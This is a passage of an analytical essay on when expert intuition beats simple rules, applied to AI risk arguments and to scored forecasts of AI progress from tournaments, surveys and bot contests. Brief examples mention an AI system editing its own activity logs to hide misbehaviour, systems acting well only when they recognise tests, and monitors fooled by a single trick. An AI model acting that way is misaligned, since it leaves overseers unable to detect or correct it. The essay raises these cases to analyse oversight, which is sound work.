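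The researchers also considered consulting the doctor only where her judgment seems to add most. Under one such policy, she is consulted about a single group of patients and the other 86% of decisions are automated. This policy would admit 54% of the patients who turn out not to need it, compared with 77% for the doctors. However, it would admit only 97.4% of the patients who do need it, compared with 99.7% for the doctors, and medical guidelines call for at least 99%. If the 724 patients resembled the full sample, about 300 of them had bad outcomes, and the policy would send home about eight of those 300, compared with about one for the doctors. The policy was also one of 2,187 that the researchers scored on the same 724 patients, so its results may be partly due to luck.

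In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) applied the idea to 500 chest X-rays that three radiologists and eight algorithms had checked for a fully or partly collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms predicted a collapse for 148 of the patients, and the radiologists correctly cleared some of them. Within this group, the radiologists' answers correlated better with the truth than any algorithm's did.

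The radiologists look worse on a simple count of correct answers. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so answering yes every time would be right 106 times. In the table, each radiologist's "no" counts as a reversal of the algorithms.

| | Reversals | Correct reversals | Correct answers out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | – | – | 106 |
| First radiologist | 35 | 18 | 107 |
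| Second radiologist | 49 | 20 | 97 |
| Third radiologist | 15 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists were right in 41% to 53% of their reversals, compared with 28% for random reversals, so all three could see something that the algorithms missed. But their reversals gave two of them only one more correct answer overall and left the other with nine fewer. A hospital might still prefer the radiologists' answers if avoiding false alarms mattered enough. The radiologists worked only from the X-rays, and might have done better if they had examined the patients. However, the study defined the correct answer as the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so any habits the profession shares would have counted as correct.

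### Telling a broken leg from a hunch

The psychologist who says that the professor will stay at home can name the fact she is relying on. Its effect is close to certain, and anyone who doubts her can check his leg. A hunch usually lacks all of these features. The near-certain effect justifies reversing the formula's prediction. Because she can name the fact and others can check it, they can accept the exception without knowing anything about her track record.

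Blood thinners have only some of these features. A doctor can name them and a colleague can check for them, but they raise the risk of severe bleeding without making it certain, so they belong in the formula as another cue. The better bail judges didn't need a decisive fact to justify their exceptions, because a count of outcomes showed that the exceptions were worth making.

Some facts are grounds for doubting every prediction a formula makes. Recht points out that statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes, and that medical risk scores can stay the same for decades. A doctor who knows that a new treatment has halved the death rate has good reason to distrust an old table of death rates, and she can show her colleagues the evidence.

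In debates about AI risk, the objections that meet this standard tend to be narrow. Suppose a company says it will catch a misbehaving system by reading its activity logs, and an engineer discovers that the system has permission to edit them. Anyone with access can check this, and it almost certainly means the logs can't be relied on to expose a system that is hiding something. The password file in MIRI's dialogue has the same kind of flaw. Optimistic forecasts can have broken legs as well. Suppose someone extends a trend to predict that a company will train a much larger model by next summer. If the only data centre big enough won't have electricity until the year after, that is a strong objection.

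Broader objections usually fail because their effect is uncertain. A common worry is that a system may behave well in tests only because it recognises them. This worry is clear and researchers can check for it, but a system that recognises tests won't necessarily cause a disaster. On the other side, people say that language models only predict text, which describes how developers first train them but doesn't settle what the models can do. Both points may be good reasons to adjust a probability, as the professor's tiredness was. The claim that AI is unprecedented is broader still, and it doesn't by itself indicate whether the danger is greater or smaller than past cases suggest.

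No formula has a known record of predicting AI catastrophes, so people have to use their heads, as Meehl said they mostly must. His standard still helps in deciding which objections should change a person's mind outright. The researcher who thinks the safety plan will fail can give two or three reasons, and other people can check whether any of them is a broken leg. If those reasons don't fully explain her confidence, she is in effect claiming to be like the few good bail judges. To support that claim, she would need a record of how often she had been right when she felt this way before.

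## When intuition can be learned, and whether AI risk is such a case

Few experts keep a record of their hunches. Even when there is no record, a funder can ask whether an AI researcher has ever had a chance to learn the intuition she claims to have. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out how to answer such questions, though they began with opposing views of expert intuition.

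Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how the man would do. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but his conviction didn't fade, and he later called it the "illusion of validity". Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose intuitions seemed to work, starting with fire crew commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein reported that they had expected to disagree on many issues and found their sharpest differences were emotional.

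### How a fire commander decides

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents they had commanded. The interviews covered 156 moments at which a commander could have chosen differently. The commanders had thought of more than one option at only 28 of these, and had compared options at only 16. More than 80% of the time, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and knew at once what to do.

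If a plan seemed doubtful, the commander imagined carrying it out and looked for problems. In one incident, a semi-conscious woman hung from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander thought of the standard harness, pictured his crew turning her over to fasten it, and saw that this would endanger her and them. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind. All this took less than a minute. The belt was too big for her and she slipped out of it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have used a plain rope.

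Kahneman and Klein both accept the explanation of such judgments given by Herbert Simon, who studied chess masters: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." Something in the scene calls up a memory of similar scenes, and the memory includes what to do. The commander needn't know which features he is responding to. This explanation makes tacit knowledge less mysterious, but it also implies a limit, because people can't recognise patterns they have had no chance to learn.

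The fire study describes how commanders decide, but it doesn't measure how often they are right. It relied on the commanders' memories, and nobody compared their decisions with a formula's. As Kahneman and Klein explain, researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking the experts' colleagues, while those in Kahneman's compare experts with the best possible use of the available information. A clinician who is better than her students but worse than an equation can pass the first test and fail the second. The two traditions therefore disagreed partly about what counts as doing well.

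### The two conditions

The rest of the disagreement came from studying different kinds of work. Kahneman and Klein concluded that people develop skilled intuition only where there are stable links between cues and outcomes, and only if they get enough practice with quick, clear feedback.

Fire commanders get quick feedback on their judgments. A commander who sprays water on what he believes is the seat of a fire expects the smoke to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds. In one factory fire it didn't, and the commander concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Few professionals learn of a mistake so soon. Larrick and Feiler (2015) point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that a clinical psychologist may never know for certain whether a diagnosis was right. Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time,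 whereas people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

Practice doesn't help if the cues predict nothing. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a trader trying to predict a share price, which already reflects whatever the public knows. But the cues don't have to be perfectly reliable. Poker players can learn to recognise good bets even though they will lose many of them.

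Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

These conditions explain much of the record since 1954. Researchers have found only weak cues to grades, parole violations and job performance. Kahneman and Klein argue that a formula does better on such problems because statistical analysis can detect weak cues and the formula applies them consistently. They knew of no study in this tradition in which clinicians had missed a strong cue that the formula used.

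The theory that intuition can be learned only in predictable environments becomes circular if the only evidence that an environment is predictable is that experts do well in it. Kahneman and Klein admit that predictability is sometimes hard to judge in advance. A better test is whether some other method, such as a formula, can predict the outcomes from the cues.

### Why confidence doesn't settle it

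An expert can't tell by introspection whether she meets the conditions. Kahneman and Klein give the example of people guessing a graduating student's grade average after hearing that she could read fluently at four. Most immediately think of a grade about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered an easier question, how precocious she was, and early reading is only weakly related to later grades. But the guess comes to mind as readily as a skilled judgment would.

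Confidence often depends on how well information fits together, whatever its quality, so several flimsy facts that all point the same way can make a person very sure. People on both sides of the AI debate could be making this mistake. Someone asking whether a far more capable system would be dangerous may instead be judging how helpful today's chatbots seem, or how much a safety plan resembles one that failed in another field.

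Some experts do know their limits. In *SciPredict* (2026), scientists predicted the results of experiments in the natural sciences. They were right about 20% of the time overall, but about 80% of the time on questions they considered the most predictable and about 5% on those they thought only an experiment could answer. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people in fields with standard methods and clear feedback seem to know where their expertise ends. But people who lack the skill don't know that they lack it, and they can sound as sure as those who have it.

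### Professions where experts do well

Kahneman and Klein drew on an earlier review, *Competence in experts*, by the psychologist James Shanteau (1992). Shanteau argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of task. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

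| Experts tend to do well | Experts tend to do poorly |
|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | It changes |
| They judge objects | They judge behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | Experts disagree |
| The problem is fairly predictable | It is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | Feedback is unavailable |
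| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem can be broken into parts | It can't be broken into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

The professions differ in many of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which features matter most. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are good at some parts of their work and bad at others. An auditor may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices and much less skilled at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal.

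Applying the conditions to a whole profession is therefore a mistake. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which argues for using experts to evaluate AI systems, cites Kahneman and Klein and suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning "may meet" their conditions. Some may, but Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. "AI expert" is an even broader category than either of these.

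### Four judgments about AI

Predicting what a current model will do in an experiment is the most favourable case for learning intuition, because the researcher can run the experiment, often get a clear result within days, and try again. But experts did badly in the best direct test of such predictions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave researchers descriptions of two competing ideas from a published paper, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and asked which had done better on a set of tests. Panels of five judged 45 pairs in areas that included alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

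The panels' majority answers were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin. The most accurate researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was right 60% of the time. The researchers sided with their own panel's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, so the researchers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance. With only 45 pairs, some of the panels' poor accuracy could be bad luck. Panels with a true accuracy of 60% would score this badly about one time in twelve.

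The outcomes were partly predictable, however. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs. With the help of a program that looked up related papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. It was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs that the researchers judged. So the descriptions contained useful cues, and the model could learn them from feedback. The researchers probably had too little feedback to do the same. Someone who tests one pair of ideas every two weeks would need about 230 years to test 6,000 pairs. The researchers also spent only about nine minutes on each pair and worked from written summaries, so they might do better with a model they use every day.

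A claim that a proposed safeguard has a flaw can also get quick feedback. If the researcher says that a monitoring system will miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, a team can try to sneak some past it. A successful attack proves her right, but a failed one may only mean that the team wasn't clever enough. And if a company drops a plan on her advice, nobody learns whether it would have worked. Larrick and Feiler describe the same problem in hiring, where managers see how the people they hired turn out but not how the people they rejected would have done. A researcher could become very good at finding flaws this way and still have a poor idea of how often a flaw would make a plan fail.

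Forecasts of how fast capabilities will grow get clear but slow feedback. A forecast of next year's test scores takes a year to check, so a researcher gets only a few dozen rounds of practice in a career, and the technology changes between them. She may also be good at only one part of the task. Larrick and Feiler note that sports experts can estimate the likely margin of victory in a football game but can't tell which teams will beat that estimate. Similarly, someone could know the recent trend in AI very well but be unable to predict when progress will depart from it.

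A finding sometimes cited to show that AI experts have no skill at long-range forecasts was the result of a spreadsheet error. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive and concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this conclusion to the spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes one piece of evidence against the experts, but it doesn't show that they forecast well. Scored forecasts are a better guide to their skill than either paper.

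The judgment people care about most is whether a far more capable system would cause a catastrophe. Nobody has observed such a system, so this judgment gets no direct feedback, and there is no table of past cases. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who enter a burning skyscraper in which something has unexpectedly damaged the heat shielding around the structural supports. They have real experience of fires, but not of one like this, and AI researchers' experience of current models may have the same gap.

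The engineer who thinks the fears are overblown has the same problem, and he may find it harder to notice because every year without a catastrophe can feel like confirmation. But if the danger comes only from systems far more capable than today's, both he and the researcher should expect no catastrophe yet, so its absence does little to show which of them is right.

Other professions prepare people for disasters they have never experienced. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students learn from thousands of past studies before they see patients, and that pilots practise emergencies in simulators. But the people who build a flight simulator know how an aircraft behaves when an engine fails. To build a simulator for advanced AI, people would need to know how systems that don't exist yet would behave, which is what the researcher and the engineer disagree about.

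Skill at building AI is also different from knowledge of the arguments about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 63% of AI experts were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources. Those who knew such concepts saw more risk, and the paper suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. However, people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Knowing the term also doesn't make anyone good at forecasting, so the survey weakens the engineer's claim to authority but does little to strengthen the researcher's.

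### Does skill from another field carry over?

The researcher has a good reply, which is that she trained her intuition in computer security or mathematics, where feedback is plentiful, and now applies it to AI. Yudkowsky's appeal to the security mindset depends on this kind of reply.

Larrick and Feiler report that superior performance in one field rarely transfers to others. Even within chess, masters recalled positions from real games much better than novices, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. If intuition is recognition, the researcher's skill carries over only where the new field contains the same patterns and they lead to the same results. She also has to be able to tell when the patterns are missing or lead to different results.

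Some patterns probably recur. In MIRI's dialogue about the password file, two protections looked separate but would fall to the same attack. A plan in which one AI system monitors another has the same flaw if a single trick fools both, and someone from computer security might spot this sooner than others. A mathematician might be quicker to notice a missing step in an argument that a system is safe. But people in neither field learn how often training will produce a system that tries to exploit the gap, and whether the plan fails depends heavily on that.

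Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI doom at around 5%, argued in 2023 that the security mindset is a poor guide to training AI. In computer security, a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks today may soon block almost none, because attackers learn to get round it. Training is a mathematical procedure that adjusts a system to score better, and it doesn't try to defeat the people running it. Pope concluded that a method that gives a system good values 99% of the time would be close to a full solution, since it would go on working.

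Pope also argued that computer security and alignment research provide different feedback. Break-ins are obvious, but alignment researchers often can't agree on whether someone has found a real flaw in a proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to value human happiness, as recognised from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's plan would work, but pointed out that the objection depends on beliefs about how training shapes a powerful system, which are hard to test. If Pope is right, a computer security expert can spend years finding fault with alignment proposals without getting the kind of feedback that made her good at security.

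Pope's other evidence is weaker because it is a single wrong guess. Yudkowsky had assumed that a well-known method for generating images couldn't have worked on the first try, but its inventor said that it had, in less than a day. Still, the guess was about how difficult machine learning problems are, which Yudkowsky's intuition is supposed to be good at judging.

One reader replied to Pope that the system produced by training could be an adversary if it is intelligent and has the wrong goals, even though the training procedure itself is not one. The reader argued that people therefore need to think like security professionals when they choose what to train for, before any adversary exists. The reader also asked whether methods that work on a system that isn't thinking about those methods would still work on one that is. Pope agreed that the security mindset is appropriate once a misaligned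 AI exists, and he had already accepted that it applies to users who try to manipulate a chatbot.

They still disagreed about how often training would produce a hostile system. The reader thought most training goals would miss the narrow target of good values, and Pope thought success was much easier. Experience in computer security can't settle this, because security work starts with an adversary who already exists.

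A lesson from security does apply to one of Pope's own suggestions, though. Extra safeguards add little protection if a single failure can defeat them all. Pope expected that people could turn a 99% reliable method into a nearly perfect one, for example by training several systems and having them check each other. If three systems each have a 1% chance of turning out badly and the failures are independent, the chance that all three do is one in a million. If the same training mistake would spoil all three, that chance could be as high as 1%.

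### A judgment without training behind it

The researcher may still be right about catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein stress that intuitions based on rules of thumb are often right, though less trustworthy than those based on specific experience. Her forecast doesn't meet their conditions, so her feeling of certainty adds little to the reasons she can give, but the strength of those reasons is unchanged.

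A funder who stops giving weight to her certainty should also stop giving weight to the engineer's calm, since it fails the same conditions. He should go back to whatever estimate the arguments and experiments support without either person's hunch. He shouldn't conclude from setting the hunches aside that the risk is low, or that it is 50%.

The funder can also ask the expert to explain a particular flaw she sees in a safety plan. Kahneman and Klein observe that chess champions such as Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find on their own, but that the weaker players could see the champion was right once someone led them through the position. If someone has a rare talent for noticing flaws in safety plans, others should often be able to check it in the same way. If the expert can't get other capable people to see the flaw, she may still be right, but the funder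 has no more reason to believe her than before he asked.

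## How forecasts about AI have fared against simple rules

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe, but researchers have scored many forecasts of how quickly AI would improve and compared some of them with simple rules. The nearest precedent is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reported on 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living and who gave him tens of thousands of forecasts over nearly two decades. He found no subject on which they clearly did better than crude rules, such as predicting that a recent trend would continue.

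A trend line is even cruder than Burgess's parole score, because it uses only the earlier values of a single quantity. Tetlock's experts could look up those values too, and they knew much more.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a similar comparison on threats to humanity. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record on short-range forecasting questions. The rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute, the tournament had four stages and rewarded people for accuracy and for arguments that made other participants' forecasts more accurate.

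The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been around the 3rd percentile among the participants. But individual participants failed to beat two rules that required no knowledge of the subject, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

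Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who does better than 84% of the others. There is weak evidence that the median was slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. Goldberg's psychologists had also done better as a group than individually.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

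| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but this is weaker evidence of skill than it looks because the questions aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that one surprise affected all four results. Each result alone is only two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The four together would be about 65 times as probable if the questions were independent, but the true ratio may not be much higher than for a single question.

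The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on climate technology, where they had again expected more change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the experts may have done better on AI because specialists expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress rapidly.

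The institute's comparison with the two rules pools all the resolved questions, so it can't show that a trend line would have predicted progress in AI. The no-change rule wouldn't have, since the benchmark scores rose a long way, so its good overall result must have come from other questions. For the Olympiad, there was no trend to extend because AI systems had no series of past medals.

### Short-range accuracy and beliefs about extinction

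The institute had hoped that participants' short-range accuracy would help show whose views on long-term danger deserve trust. But the correlations between their accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The accurate forecasters in this group were neither generally calm nor generally alarmed, so a regulator can't cite them to dismiss either the worried AI researcher or the unworried engineer.

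Short-range skill may still help people judge long-range risks. Testing this would require comparing people's short-range scores with their long-range scores, but nobody has long-range scores yet, so the tournament could only compare short-range scores with opinions. The short-range scores were also noisy, since they rested on 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and the participants were a fairly select group. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in the accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.30 between skill and worry would show up as 0.15. The tournament is good evidence against a very strong link, but it could have missed a moderate one.

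The researcher might reply that superforecasters tend to be less worried than experts about AI, and that they also underestimated its progress the most. The first claim holds in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. If superforecasters did underestimate AI progress the most, the sceptics may have reason to raise their estimate.

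They probably should, but not by enough to close the gap. An estimate of catastrophe depends on how fast AI advances and on how dangerous advanced AI would be, and benchmark scores bear directly only on the first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives some idea of how much the speed of progress matters. It reports forecasts, collected in 2026, of the probability that by 2100 a catastrophe related to AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid.

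Suppose someone accepts both figures, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 80% because the benchmark results surprised her. Her estimate of catastrophe more than doubles, from 3.6% to 8.4%, but the worried experts' 20% is more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Even allowing for the different definitions of catastrophe, most of that gap must come from disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI would be, which none of the tournament's benchmark questions tested.

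### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The tournament's participants made their forecasts in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. A survey by the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, by which time anyone interested in AI knew about language models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped analyse the answers of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X.

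The respondents were far from representative of experts. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would outperform human workers at every task, at lower cost. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
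|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
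| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that the AI starts with and 1 is the score of human experts.

The median forecast came closer than the no-change rule in every row but the last. This is a better result than individuals achieved in the tournament, but the field was changing quickly, which makes predicting no change a poor strategy. The comparison also makes the respondents look a little more accurate than they were, because it uses their median.

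The combined forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because forecasts that were too low offset others that were too high. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made after it was about 10% too high.

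The revenue forecast is an example of a trend that misled people. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was already out of date, and that growth would have raised it to between $9 billion and $14 billion. Epoch AI later calculated that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, which the same growth would have raised to between $13 billion and $19 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, so a correct starting figure would have reduced the error but still left the forecasts far too low.

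The survey also asked respondents to estimate the chance that OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risk would rise in several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0, so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.250 that someone would have scored by answering 50% each time.

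Three questions are too few to establish much, and OpenAI decided the ratings itself. But the forecasters were most wrong about weapons, where many doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. They were judging the effects of AI in the world, with no series of past scores to guide them.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The two groups answered the benchmark questions about equally accurately. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People can agree about next year's benchmark results and still disagree about what they mean, since someone who expects rapid progress may think that benchmarks have little to do with replacing human workers.

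### The expert panel

A yearly survey tests few forecasts, so the Forecasting Research Institute has been asking the same panel new questions every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's members as computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the questions are still open, but where results have begun to come in, the typical forecast has again been too low.

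In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A commenter pointed out, however, that the set had only 15 problems. The model had solved five of them, about three more than the experts' forecast for 2026.

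The panel's next error, on software tasks, was clearer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can take a human expert before a model's success rate falls below 80%. When the panel considered this in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

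The panel did worst on mathematics. In August and September 2025, its experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. They put it at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). One wrote that current AI did not seem able to do such creative work "at all". A year later, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude then proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. Computers have checked the proof.

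A simple rule would have done no better than the experts. Many of the forecasters who gave low figures argued from the past record of one solution to the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the experts' figures. But the old rate came from mathematicians working without such AI systems, and the question was whether they would change it.

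Some of the same forecasters also argued that the prize rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and the award. They may still get a good score for 2027, depending on how the panel's organisers settle the question. They would deserve it for reading the rules carefully, but it wouldn't show that they had judged AI correctly.

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, and the superforecasters raised theirs by about twice as much. The superforecasters' estimates are now close to the experts', and on some questions they expect faster progress. For instance, the median superforecaster expects METR's measure to reach eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does.

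### Bots against professional forecasters

Language models can also make forecasts, and they have improved quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between bots and people. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season from January to May 2026, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus compared them with a team of the top ten bots.

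| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 93% of the time, so the contest was a tie. Individually, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. The bots' result also depends on which bots are on the team. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so averaging does not help much when most of the forecasts are poor. Choosing the top ten after the season favours the bots somewhat, because some will have finished there by luck.

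The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued in a straight line, the models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a margin of error running from December 2025 to January 2028.

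The expert panel later forecast when AI would beat the same benchmark. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, by the commercial forecasting firm Good Judgment, gives median forecasts of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Reaching parity is a lower bar than winning, and the superforecasters' scores date from 2024, so the panel's forecasts may prove more accurate than they now appear. For 2026, though, the straight line was the better guide, and anyone on the panel could have used it.

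### How much of this repeats Meehl's result

The tournament partly supports extending Meehl's finding about counsellors and parole boards to AI experts. Well-informed people, many with outstanding records, did no better than rules a clerk could apply.

However, the institute itself points out that many of the tournament's questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On unlikely events, the no-change rule can beat a forecaster whose probabilities are all correct. Suppose 20 unrelated events each have a 5% chance of happening, and a forecaster says so. There is a 36% chance that none of them happens. In that case the rule gets a perfect score and the forecaster doesn't, even though the rule in effect wrongly gave each event a 0% chance. Meehl's comparisons had little of this problem, because parole violations and poor grades are common.

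Extending a trend also takes judgment, because somebody has to choose which trend to extend. METR's measure stood at 1.5 hours in April 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which was the experts' median forecast. If it doubles every four months, it reaches about 6.4 hours. A forecaster has to decide whether to prefer the faster rate because recent models have improved faster, or the slower rate because it rests on more years of data. Dawes thought that experts were useful for choosing what to measure, and a good record for trend lines partly reflects good choices by the people who drew them.

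Metaculus, however, analysed all the AI forecasts on its platform and found that its combined forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. A critic had described the results on yes-or-no questions as close to chance, and Metaculus replied that a Brier score of 0.207 is better than chance. That is right, but the margin is modest. Always answering 50% scores 0.250, and a well-calibrated forecaster who was always 71% sure of one answer or the other would score about 0.207. The analysis doesn't contradict the tournament, because chance is easier to beat than a sensible trend line.

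A funder estimating next year's AI capabilities has good reason to start from a trend and the median of several people's forecasts, and to be wary when a researcher or engineer departs from both without giving a reason the funder can check. The funder should also allow for a forecast being too low, since most forecasts of AI's abilities have been.

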